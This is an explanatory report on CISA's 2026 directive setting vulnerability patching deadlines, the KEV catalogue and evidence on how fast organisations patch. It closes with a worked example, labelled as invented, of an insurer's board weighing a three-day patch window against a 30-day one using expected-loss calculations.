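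Press accounts differed on which flaws must be fixed within three days. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reported that a flaw had to meet three of the four criteria. CyberScoop gave the example of a flaw that meets all four, which could be mistaken for the rule. The security company Tenable wrote that any listed flaw giving total control had to be fixed in three days. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, provides the full decision table in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, its guide for people implementing the directive.

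| Reachable from the internet? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if in the KEV catalogue | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
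| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next upgrade |

The Record's version is correct. The deadline is three days when at least three of the four answers are "yes", counting total control as a "yes". Tenable's version is too strict, because a listed flaw that gives total control has a 14-day deadline if outsiders cannot reach the system and attackers cannot automate the attack.

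The longer deadlines do not depend only on how many criteria a flaw meets. A listed flaw gets at most 14 days, even if it meets none of the other criteria. An unlisted flaw that gives an attacker total control and is easy to exploit automatically gets 60 days if it is on an internal system.

CISA calls the check for intruders "forensic triage". It is necessary because a patch fixes the flaw but does not remove an attacker who has already used it to get in. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, CISA's suggested timetable starts when the flaw enters the catalogue. Staff should decide within two hours whether the check is needed, then copy the data in the machine's memory before they patch, because switching the machine off destroys that data. They should finish a report within 72 hours. An agency could patch within three days and still fail to finish the investigation.

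### Three vulnerabilities classified

The first flaw below is real, and the other two are invented.

| Vulnerability | Internet-facing? | In KEV? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws on an agency's public website | Yes | Yes | Probably | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Flaw in an internal payroll server | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Flaw in the document reader on staff laptops | No | No | No | Total | Next upgrade |

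PHP is a programming language that runs many of the world's websites. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that in October 2026 attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP that could give them control of a web server without a password. The story appeared on a Tuesday, so agencies had two days left. The table assumes that CISA had put the flaws in the catalogue, which is how it usually sets such a deadline. Whether an attacker could automate every step doesn't affect the deadline, because the other three answers already determine it.

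Suppose attackers elsewhere start using the payroll server's flaw on day 10 and CISA lists it. The agency now has three days left to fix it instead of 50, and it must also look for intruders. A manager who scheduled the repair for day 55 needs to hear about the listing within hours.

An agency can also get a longer deadline by reducing the danger. If a public server has an unlisted flaw that meets the other three criteria, taking the server off the internet extends the deadline from three days to 60. If the flaw is listed and meets the same three criteria, taking the server offline does not change the deadline.

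The laptop flaw is the most debatable result. An attacker has to persuade an employee to open a malicious file, so the attack is hard to automate, but opening the file gives the attacker total control of the program. The agency is allowed to leave the flaw until the next scheduled major upgrade, which could be years away. CISA's explanation of the 2021 directive warns, as the Australian guide does, about attackers chaining minor flaws together. A company that copies the table should set a maximum delay, such as six months, for any patch it postpones.

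### Can agencies meet the deadlines?

CISA tested the new deadlines against one large agency's records. Only 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities needed fixing in three days, and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The remaining 39% or so must have fallen into the 14-day and 60-day groups.

These percentages measure the number of flaws, not the work needed to fix them. If the agency had 100,000 open flaws, 1% would be 1,000 urgent repairs, some of which would also require an investigation. CISA did not name the agency, and it may not be typical of the more than one hundred agencies. The 1% could also grow as attackers automate more exploits and CISA lists more flaws. Tod Beardsley knows the catalogue well because he used to run the KEV section at CISA, though he is now a vice president at a security company. He expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he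 was "dubious" that so many agencies could meet them.

CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the deadlines, so there will be no good figures on compliance before 2027.

Butera and a colleague cited the telecommunications company Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations in general had fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* adds that this was 11 days longer than a year earlier, and that exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way in for attackers, accounting for 31% of breaches.

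The 26% somewhat understates progress, because a company that patches 999 of its 1,000 affected servers has not "fully" fixed the flaw, although an attacker needs only the one that remains. The 43-day figure understates how long repairs take. Organisations fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, so 43 days can hardly be the median for all of them and presumably covers only finished repairs. A director who sees a median repair time should ask whether it includes flaws that are still open.

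Verizon's data show how far a three-day deadline is from ordinary practice, but they cover many kinds of organisations, so they do not measure how federal agencies perform.

### How soon attackers move

Before frontier AI, attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, according to CISA's explanation of the 2021 directive. But they exploited 42% of those on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days.

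On those figures, even an agency that patched everything on day three would have patched half of the exploited flaws after the first attack. Cutting its deadline from 14 days to three would have let it patch less than an additional quarter of the exploited flaws before the first attack, a smaller gain than the change in deadline suggests. However, the first victim is usually somebody else, and many attackers start using a flaw only after others have shown that it works, so an agency that patches on day three still avoids much of the danger.

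More recently, the security company Qualys studied over a billion repair records for KEV-listed flaws from 10,000 organisations over four years. According to VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder*, the share of critical flaws still open a week after disclosure rose from 56% to 63%, even though the organisations were handling 6.5 times as many vulnerabilities as in 2022.

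Qualys also examined 52 flaws that attackers had weaponised. Fixed Intel reports that organisations patched 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them, and that attackers had exploits for half of them before any patch existed. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the study's average time to exploit as minus seven days, negative because attackers so often moved first. A few flaws exploited in secret for months could produce that average, so the finding about half of the flaws is more informative. The 52 flaws were selected for being dangerous, so they are not typical, and Qualys has a commercial interest because it sells tools for faster patching.

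Most of this research covers years before Claude Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much difference AI has made. There is now some direct evidence that attackers use AI on patches. Google reported in November 2026 that criminals were using language models and AI agents to take security patches apart, work out which flaws they fix and exploit those flaws, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). This is what CISA was worried about in June, but it doesn't establish how many days attackers save.

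### Does a KEV listing speed up patching in private firms?

The KEV catalogue is an unusually good test of whether official warnings change what companies do. Private firms are free to ignore it, and researchers can check whether they repaired the listed flaws because CISA names each flaw and dates each entry. Researchers cannot measure the effect of a ministerial letter about general cyber risk as precisely.

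Bitsight (2024), a company that scans organisations' systems from outside, compared how long more than a million organisations, including companies, schools and local governments, took to fix listed and unlisted flaws. According to The Record, the median was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones, so organisations fixed listed flaws about 3.5 times as fast.

Part of that difference arises because listed flaws tend to be more severe, and companies would fix those sooner even without CISA's list. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* compares flaws of similar severity and reports that organisations fixed critical listed flaws 2.6 times faster than critical unlisted ones, and high-severity listed flaws 1.8 times faster than high-severity unlisted ones. Bitsight, in *Slicing through CISA's KEV Catalog*, took this to mean that people pay attention when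 CISA calls a flaw serious.

That is probably true, but the comparison does not prove it. CISA lists a flaw only if attackers are known to use it and a remedy exists. A security team may therefore hurry because it read about attacks in the news or got an urgent message from the software's maker, without ever looking at the catalogue. The study also found that organisations fixed listed flaws 2.5 times faster if ransomware gangs used them. Listing cannot explain that difference, since both groups of flaws were listed. The most likely explanation is fear of the attack itself.

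Researchers could separate the two influences by studying flaws that attackers had exploited in public for months before CISA listed them. If companies began to patch much faster in the week after the listing, the listing would be the best explanation. There may be plenty of such flaws. VulnCheck, which sells a rival list, says its evidence of exploitation often predates CISA's entry by days, months or years.

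A binding order seems to have more effect than a public list. Federal agencies were 56% more likely than private organisations to meet CISA's deadlines, according to The Register. Both groups saw the same list, so the legal duty plausibly explains the difference, though CISA also helps agencies and monitors their progress. Even so, organisations as a whole missed 60% of the deadlines. The median time to patch was 174 days, so a company can patch several times faster after an official warning and still be exposed for almost six months.

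### Contracts and cloud services

The directive applies to a contractor only if its contract requires it, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts and decide which ones to change. Inside Privacy expects new contract terms to include the deadlines for some contractors. A company that runs a benefits website for an agency could then have to patch within three days because of a clause its board never discussed.

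Cloud companies face a firmer deadline under FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use. FedRAMP had planned to make new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period to the start of 2028. Six days after CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the mandatory date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, but FedRAMP will notify every agency that they are on such a plan. After 7 March, it will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules.

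FedRAMP is stricter than CISA in that a provider must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they cannot. Under CISA's table, that assumption would shorten the deadline for an unlisted flaw on an internet-facing system from 60 days to 14 if the flaw gives attackers partial control, and from 14 days to three if it gives them total control. But FedRAMP is more flexible about how and when a provider responds. A provider may reduce the danger of a flaw by means other than patching, such as blocking access from the internet, and may miss a deadline for a listed flaw if it has a valid technical reason.

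The rule may affect cloud companies with federal customers more than the agencies it was written for. CISA did not penalise agencies under the old directive, but a cloud company that loses its certification could lose those customers. These companies' boards should already know whether management will be ready by March.

The directive is only advice for other companies, although CISA strongly encourages them to adopt something similar. A client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warned that people might mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow. The warning is sensible, because a board that demands every critical patch within three days would be copying the deadline without the sorting of vulnerabilities that makes it possible.

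### The case against haste

CISA accepted under the 2021 directive that a patch can do more harm than the flaw it repairs. When that happens, CISA removes the flaw from its catalogue until the maker has corrected the patch. But somebody has to install a bad patch before the problem is known, and the organisations that patch fastest are most likely to be first. Waiting a few days lets a company learn from other people's failures. Former security officials have warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime if staff are not careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

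Some systems cannot be patched. A water company may run pumps with a controller whose maker went out of business, or one that it can stop only once a year. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) examined every KEV entry up to July 2025 for its relevance to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Most of the flaws could affect such equipment, but only 13% of the entries included a workaround or other protection from the maker as an alternative to patching. The paper also reports some early success in designing alternatives based on how each flaw and exploit works.

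Under the old directive, CISA told agencies to take such systems off their networks or isolate them, and it gave no waivers. This is usually good advice for an old office server, but for the pumps, engineers may then have to visit each site instead of controlling it from one room, which costs money and can create new dangers.

The catalogue also lags behind attacks by design. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), a paper on ranking flaws, points out that CISA can list a flaw only after attackers have used it and someone has publicly confirmed this, so flaws used in quiet attacks on a few targets may never be listed. CISA says it updates the catalogue within 24 hours of learning that a flaw has been exploited, but it may not learn this for months. Wiley Rein criticised the new guidance for not addressing flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

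The first half of that criticism is only partly fair, because an unlisted flaw still gets a three-day deadline if it meets the other three criteria. That is an improvement on waiting for the flaw to be added to the catalogue. The second half is right, though no patching deadline could cover a flaw that has no patch.

None of these objections justifies waiting months to patch. In late 2023 CISA reported that attackers had broken into a federal agency through a critical flaw in Adobe ColdFusion, a tool for building websites, after the agency had missed the KEV deadline by more than three months. The time needed to test a patch cannot explain a delay that long.

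### The outages of November 2026

The argument about patching too quickly became public in November 2026, when several large organisations' systems failed within a week of each other. Many people suspected a cyberattack, and some commentators then blamed hurried patching. Judging by the stated causes, neither explanation accounts for all the failures.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Tied to a security patch? |
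|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer | Not stated |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | New cables carried more data than an older system could handle | No |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | No |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | Not stated |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue | No |
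| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance | Yes, by the director of national intelligence |

The aviation failure did the most damage, grounding flights nationwide for more than four hours. Workers at a site in Arkansas had been replacing old copper wire with fibre optic cable, which is maintenance unrelated to software flaws. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage but did not explain what its network fix was for.

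Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that the incidents were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that each had a different cause. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the administration saw "zero" indication of a link, and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack.

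The evidence for blaming patches comes mainly from the NSA outage. Clayton told Fox News that some systems there did "not come back up" as expected after staff patched them in response to October's PHP alert. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The NSA mentioned only a temporary problem during scheduled routine maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account but much less specific.

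This incident is weak evidence against the three-day rule. The network that failed carries classified information, so it is a national security system and the directive does not apply to it. The outage also came three weeks after CISA's order on PHP, which is most of the time a cautious manager would want for testing. Still, the incident shows that a well-funded agency with expert staff can break its own network while repairing a flaw.

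The headline of ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) matches the NSA's statement but goes slightly further than Clayton's testimony. He attributed the group of outages to maintenance and technical changes, a broader category than fixing vulnerabilities. Some experts told ABC News that his account was plausible, but Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, complained that the public had received only "little bits of information". His complaint is fair, since most of the explanations were a sentence or two from the organisations responsible, and no outside investigator had checked them.

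On the day the NSA's network failed, CISA urged organisations to install another urgent update, which fixed a flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies depend on. A security start-up had found the flaw with help from AI. Companies reduce the danger of a bad update by installing it on a few machines first and keeping a tested way to reverse it. A company that has always allowed two weeks for this will need to automate much of the work to finish in three days.

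## A worked example of signing off a patch window

CISA's three-day deadline is for federal agencies, so a private company has to work out for itself how much faster patching is worth. Suppose a property insurer gives its staff 30 days to patch the most dangerous flaws on internet-facing systems. The chief operating officer (COO) asks the board to keep that limit, because staff need time to test patches and can take the claims system offline only at weekends. The CISO proposes three days. The insurer and its numbers are invented, but a real company could do the same calculation with its own figures.

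The 30-day limit is already a decision to accept risk. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists four ways a company can respond to a flaw: accept the risk, mitigate it, transfer part of it (for example, by buying insurance) or avoid it by removing the software. The guide notes that a company accepts the risk of its software by default. The insurer therefore accepts the risk of every unpatched flaw for up to 30 days without anyone signing off on it.

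### Exposure and expected loss

The insurer's exposure, D, is the total number of days its flaws stay open. Six flaws of this kind appear in a typical quarter. If each stays open for the full 30 days, D is 6 × 30 = 180 flaw-days. With a three-day limit, D falls to 6 × 3 = 18 flaw-days.

Let r be the chance that an attacker gets in through one open flaw on one day. If r is constant and the days are independent, the chance that all D flaw-days are safe is (1 − r)^D, which is almost exactly exp(−rD) when r is small. The chance of at least one compromise during the quarter is therefore about 1 − exp(−rD).

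The CISO puts r at 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The finance director estimates that a compromise would cost $20 million. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives the expected loss.

| | 30-day limit | Three-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (D) | 180 flaw-days | 18 flaw-days |
| Chance of a compromise, r = 0.0005 | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Expected quarterly loss | $1.72 million | $0.18 million |
| Chance of a compromise if AI raises r to 0.002 | 30.2% | 3.5% |
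| Expected quarterly loss | $6.05 million | $0.71 million |

The $1.72 million quarterly loss is an average. Under the 30-day limit and the lower r, the insurer would lose nothing in most quarters and $20 million in about one out of twelve.

The fourfold rise is an assumption, though there are reasons to expect some increase. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream, whose team watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and use it against government customers. The insurer can't estimate from one incident how much r has risen. The number of flaws may rise too, since Microsoft fixed more than 600 in July 2026, a record.

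### The break-even rate

The COO expects hurried patches to cause an extra $0.24 million in outages each quarter under a three-day limit, or $40,000 for each of the six patches. After subtracting that cost, the three-day limit still saves about $1.30 million a quarter if r is 0.0005, and $5.10 million if it is 0.002.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) studied this trade-off in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, weighing the risk of installing a faulty patch too early against the risk of leaving a flaw open too long. Adam Shostack, a co-author, later wrote that makers had replaced about one patch in six, mostly within about 30 days. At that rate the insurer would install about one faulty patch a quarter, and the COO's estimate would allow $240,000 to clean up after it. That is probably generous, because a maker may replace a patch that never caused an outage.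 But the data are more than 20 years old, so the insurer should check them against its own records.

The board can also ask how low r would have to be for the COO to be right. Patching on day 3 instead of day 30 closes the flaw 27 days sooner and costs $40,000 in extra outages, or about $1,480 for each day saved. With $20 million at stake, the expected loss from an open flaw is $1,480 a day when r is about 0.000074. The full formula, which counts at most one loss per quarter, gives about 0.000075.

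If r is 0.000075, an insurer with a 30-day limit would suffer a compromise through one of these flaws about once every 19 years. Few directors will have an opinion on whether r is higher, but those who expect compromises more often than that should prefer a three-day limit. They don't have to settle whether r is 0.0005 or 0.002.

The board should also ask about limits between three and 30 days. Under a seven-day limit, D is 42 and the expected loss at r = 0.0005 is about $0.42 million. If a week gives staff enough time to avoid all the extra outages, that is the total cost, the same as for the three-day limit with its outages included. But if r is 0.002, seven days costs $1.61 million and three days costs $0.95 million. The board therefore has reason to reject 30 days even if attackers don't get faster, but to choose three days over seven only if it expects them to.

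### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody publishes r for a particular company, and the insurer's own history is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the COO points out that the insurer has kept its 30-day limit for ten years without a break-in. If r had been 0.0005 throughout, the chance of avoiding a break-in for that long would be under 3%, so the CISO's estimate was probably too high for those years. But even at twice the break-even rate, where faster patching is clearly worth the money, the chance would still be about one in three. Nearly all of those years also came before attackers had AI models that could write exploits.

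The evidence on how delay affects the odds of compromise is better. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) examined 350 campaigns by 86 hacking groups from 2008 to 2020 and estimated how companies with different updating habits would have fared. Compared with updating at once, waiting a month multiplied the odds of being compromised by 4.9, and waiting three months multiplied them by 9.1. Attackers could still get into a company that updated at once in 14% to 33% of the cases in which they targeted it. The study covered five desktop products, including Microsoft Office and Flash Player, so its ratios may not hold for an insurer's web servers.

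The insurer's formula also leaves out zero-day attacks. Suppose attackers know about each of the six flaws for an average of ten days before the patch comes out. That adds 60 flaw-days whichever limit the board chooses, so D becomes 240 or 78. At r = 0.0005, the expected losses are $2.26 million and $0.76 million. The shorter limit saves almost as much as before, but the remaining expected loss is more than four times the original $0.18 million. A director who saw only the first table would think that three-day patching had nearly solved the problem.

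Attacks also come in bursts, contrary to the assumption that days are independent. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) uses a Hawkes process, in which the attack rate jumps by β after each attack and then decays at speed ξ towards a baseline α. The long-run average rate is αξ/(ξ − β). In one of the paper's simulations, α is 27, β is 9 and ξ is 15, which gives an average of 67.5, or two and a half times the baseline. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) adds a jump in the attack rate when someone discloses a vulnerability.

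For a given average number of break-ins, more quarters have none when break-ins come in bursts, but the bad quarters are worse. The simple formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one compromise, but it does not account for the possibility of three compromises in a week. Callegaro and colleagues note that losses may also be larger during a burst, but they lacked the data to include this in their model. If the insurer sells cyber cover, its customers may be making claims while it is dealing with its own attack.

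The $20 million figure may be the least reliable number here. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites research that puts the tail index of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. The tail index measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. At 0.65, a loss ten times as large is only about 4.5 times as rare, so the largest losses dominate the average, which never stabilizes however much data researchers collect. Statisticians call this an infinite mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found infinite means in most of the cyber losses it examined from 2008 to 2020, regardless of business sector.

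In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) analysed complaints to the French Gendarmerie and found the opposite, that the expected loss is finite. The results may differ because the two datasets cover different kinds of victim. The dispute matters most to a company that insures thousands of others. A single company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is finite, but a $20 million estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five or ten.

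### Why the board should see a range

Given these doubts, the CISO should show the directors how the answer changes with r and with the cost of a compromise. This table shows how much the three-day limit saves per quarter compared with the 30-day limit, after subtracting $0.24 million for outages.

| Cost of a compromise | r = 0.00005 | r = 0.0005 | r = 0.002 | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
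| $2 million | −$0.22 million | −$0.09 million | +$0.29 million | 0.0008 |
| $20 million | −$0.08 million | +$1.30 million | +$5.10 million | 0.000075 |
| $100 million | +$0.57 million | +$7.47 million | +$26.46 million | 0.000015 |

The COO is right in three of the nine cases. If a typical compromise costs only $2 million, the insurer should keep the 30-day limit unless r is above 0.0008. But if the board wrongly chooses three days, it wastes at most $0.24 million a quarter, whereas wrongly choosing 30 days could cost many times that. This is the best argument for the CISO's proposal, and it doesn't depend on the CISO's estimate of r.

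The range also helps directors see which facts are worth checking. For example, if an insurance policy would pay $15 million of a $20 million loss, the break-even rate rises to about 0.0003. The COO's estimate leaves out extra staff and automation. If these cost another $0.25 million a quarter, that alone would roughly double the break-even rate, to 0.00015.

A board can roughly check its spending against Gordon and Loeb's model, which Callegaro and colleagues extend. In that model, the best amount to invest in security is never more than about 37% of the expected loss, or $0.63 million a quarter for the insurer at r = 0.0005. Gordon and Loeb showed this for two particular assumptions about how spending reduces risk, so a board shouldn't treat it as a firm ceiling.

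### The decision the board signs

Suppose the directors choose three days. Their decision could fit on one page.

| Item | What the board approves |
|---|---|
| Limit | From 1 February 2027, staff patch critical flaws on internet-facing systems within three calendar days of the patch's release. A flaw counts as open until the last affected system has the patch. |
| Accepted cost | Up to $0.24 million a quarter in extra outages. |
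| Exceptions | The executive who runs the affected service may allow up to 14 days from release, and the chief executive up to 30. Only the risk committee may go further. The CISO gives written advice but cannot grant an exception. Nobody may extend a legal deadline. |
| Compensating controls | An exception begins only after staff have restricted access to the system or blocked the known attack, and someone outside the team that runs the system has tested the control. |
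| Expiry | Each exception has an end date. If nobody has renewed it by then, staff disconnect the system. Each renewal needs approval from the next level up. |
| Emergency | If a working exploit appears, an attacker uses the flaw anywhere, or a compensating control fails, any exception ends and staff have 24 hours to patch or disconnect. The CISO may disconnect a system at once and must then tell the chief executive within an hour. |
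| Proof | Staff scan all internet-facing systems daily. Each quarter, internal audit tests 50 of them at random, plus every system whose exception has ended. |
| Review | In six months, or sooner if the CISO doubles the estimate of r or outages cost more than $0.5 million in a quarter. |

The board accepts the outages as well as the deadline because otherwise the COO would take the blame for every failed patch and would have good reason to delay patching. Britain's NCSC similarly told organisations in May to make sure their risk appetite supports frequent updates and allows for some disruption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. Souppaya and Scarfone argue that managers tend to see an outage from a patch as harm the company does to itself, and an outage from an attack as somebody else's fault. They want managers to compare the two directly, since a company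 can largely control when it patches but not when criminals attack.

The wording of the limit matters because a company can make a deadline look shorter by starting the clock late. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a cloud provider's time limits start once it has evaluated a flaw. In one class of certification, the tightest limit is four days, but FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) recommends taking up to seven days to evaluate the flaw. The provider could therefore take 11 days from detection and still be on time. The insurer's clock starts when the maker releases the patch, so staff who take two days to notice it have one day left.

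Installing every patch within three days is hard, and the evidence suggests it isn't necessary. Di Tizio and colleagues found that a company could install only the updates that fix publicly known vulnerabilities, 12% of the total, without significantly changing its odds of compromise. The insurer applies its limit to an even narrower group of patches and can take longer to install the rest.

### Exceptions and their price

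A few exceptions can undo the benefit of a three-day limit. Under that limit, the insurer has 18 flaw-days of exposure a quarter, but a single 30-day exception raises the total to 45. FedRAMP requires providers to label a flaw as "accepted" and explain why if they haven't fully mitigated or fixed it within 192 days of evaluating it. That rule is useful for reporting, but the insurer shouldn't use it as a time limit, because one flaw open for 192 days creates more exposure than all six did under the 30-day limit.

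An executive deciding whether to sign an exception can also use this calculation to compare the expected loss from waiting with the harm from patching now. At r = 0.0005 and $20 million, each extra day adds about $10,000 in expected losses, so waiting from day 3 to day 14 adds about $110,000, before allowing for any compensating control. The executive should patch now if that means closing the claims system for an afternoon at a cost of $30,000, but waiting is probably right if patching means stopping payments to storm victims for two days.

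Brian Blakley, CISO of the investment firm Bellini Capital, has made this kind of choice at a payments company that handled $50 billion a year. In *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance and the limits of patching* (Zorz, 2026), he says that patching delays there were usually intentional, a trade-off between the risk of an attack and the risk of interrupting revenue. This is reasonable for a payments system, provided somebody compares the two risks each time and exceptions don't become routine.

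Under the NCSC's 2024 guidance, a decision not to update because of a staff shortage or a fear of breaking other software is one for senior leaders. The guidance assigns ownership of the risk to the business, "not the security team", according to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*. The insurer follows this by letting the head of the service sign. But that executive feels the effects of an outage immediately and may have changed jobs before an attack happens, so the insurer limits the executive's authority to 14 days and requires someone more senior to approve renewals.

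A request for an exception should give a reviewer enough detail to judge it and, if necessary, refuse it. The UK Department for Education's *Vulnerability management policy* requires a written request with the reason, the risk, the mitigations that staff will not carry out, the technical difficulties and a review date. The department's security team "should also try" to get confirmation that senior owners have approved the exception and entered it in the risk register. The insurer needs to make this confirmation mandatory, because without it a patch is overdue and no one is confirmed as responsible.

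Some systems will need repeated exceptions. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend a separate maintenance plan for similar long-term cases. If the insurer has an old claims archive that it can never patch in three days, renewing the same form every month achieves little. The board should approve a separate plan that permanently isolates the archive and sets a date for retiring it.

### Compensating controls and emergencies

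Compensating controls need to be prepared in advance. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that changing a firewall rule can take weeks or months in an organisation with a complex network. Such a company couldn't put a new control in place within a three-day limit, let alone in an emergency. In *Moving at machine speed*, the software company Box says it aims to have a temporary shield in place within the hour when a supplier's patch for an internet-facing component is two days away. The insurer could set itself a similar target and time its staff in a drill.

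A shield leaves the flaw in place. FedRAMP stops counting a flaw as reachable from the internet once a provider blocks the data that would trigger it, but it distinguishes mitigation, which reduces the risk, from remediation, which removes the flaw. Providers should still fix a KEV-listed flaw by CISA's deadline, even if they have fully mitigated it. The insurer's exceptions also keep their end dates, however good the control is, because a later change to the network could remove the protection unnoticed.

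The emergency rule applies as soon as a working exploit exists, even if nobody has reported an attack. According to Axios, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote in July that the time defenders can wait for confirmed exploitation of widely used internet-facing products "is shrinking". Changing pace during a burst of attacks also has some theoretical support. In simulations by Callegaro and colleagues, a defender who adjusted spending as attacks arrived did significantly better than one with a fixed plan.

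Staff can still test patches in an emergency. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest shortening the usual trial on a few machines to between a few minutes and a few hours. This also answers part of the COO's objection to the three-day limit. Within an hour, staff can catch a patch that stops the claims system from starting, though not one that corrupts the month-end accounts.

### Proof and the figures to report

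As Equifax found, an order to patch doesn't prove that anyone installed the patch. Souppaya and Scarfone advise companies to verify each installation and keep checking afterwards, because someone may remove the patch or restore an old version of the software from a backup.

Many companies don't scan for vulnerabilities often enough to prove that they met a three-day limit. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust told Infosecurity Magazine, in *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, that organisations typically scan once a month, or once a week at best, and some only once a quarter. BeyondTrust sells security products, but that interest doesn't affect the problem with monthly scans. If the insurer scanned monthly, it could confirm that a server was safe on the 30th but not on the third, so the board's decision requires daily scans.

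The choice of figures for the board matters as much as their accuracy. Consider two quarters at the insurer under the three-day limit.

| | Quarter A | Quarter B |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Staff patched five flaws in two days and the sixth in 60 | Staff patched all six flaws in four days |
| Patched on time | 83% | 0% |
| Median time | 2 days | 4 days |
| Exposure (D) | 70 flaw-days | 24 flaw-days |
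| Chance of a compromise, r = 0.0005 | 3.4% | 1.2% |

A board that saw only the percentage and the median would praise the staff for Quarter A and demand an explanation for Quarter B, even though the insurer was almost three times as likely to be compromised in Quarter A. Total exposure reflects the one slow repair, which the other two figures do not show.

Souppaya and Scarfone criticise simple counts for a different reason. If a company has not patched 10% of its systems, the danger depends on which systems they are. They propose a grid that groups results by the importance of the system and of the flaw. For each group, it gives the share patched on time and the mean and median time to patch. In their invented example, staff patch 95.2% of critical flaws on the most important systems by the deadline. The grid is clearly better than one percentage for the whole company, but directors would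 still miss the 60-day flaw in Quarter A unless they noticed the gap between the mean and the median.

The insurer's board should therefore see the total exposure, including flaws that are still open, and the age and owner of the oldest open flaw. It also needs the number of exceptions that executives granted and renewed, and the share of audited systems that had the patch. It should see the cost of outages beside the exposure figure, because managers can improve either one by neglecting the other. Blakley describes companies that judge technology chiefs on delivery and CISOs on risk, so both can meet their targets while the business loses. The COO and CISO should answer jointly for both figures.

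### Faster patching or fewer exposed systems

Several practitioners think reducing exposure matters more than whether the patch window is three days or 30. Blakley calls "patch faster" necessary but insufficient, and wants companies to concentrate on reducing their exposure while a repair is pending. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC argued in Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* that faster patching will help organisations only up to a point, and that they need fewer systems facing the internet. Zakir Durumeric goes further in Censys' *You Can't Out-Patch AI. You Can Out-Reduce It*, calling faster response "a losing race" and saying companies should expose nothing without a strong reason. Durumeric is a computer scientist at Stanford, but he also runs Censys, which sells tools for finding exposed systems.

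On the insurer's numbers, both sides appear to be right, but at different stages. In the version of the calculation where attackers know about each flaw for ten days before the patch, D is 240 with a 30-day limit. Shortening the limit to three days cuts D to 78, while removing half the exposed systems cuts it only to 120, assuming that flaws are spread evenly among them. At that stage, the insurer gains more from faster patching.

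Once the three-day limit is in place, 60 of the remaining 78 flaw-days come before a patch exists. Moving from three days to one would be very hard and cut D only from 78 to 66. Removing half the exposed systems would cut it to 39 and leave staff fewer urgent patches to install. So "a losing race" is too strong for a move from 30 days to three, but it's a fair warning to a board that plans to spend its next million dollars on getting from three days to one.

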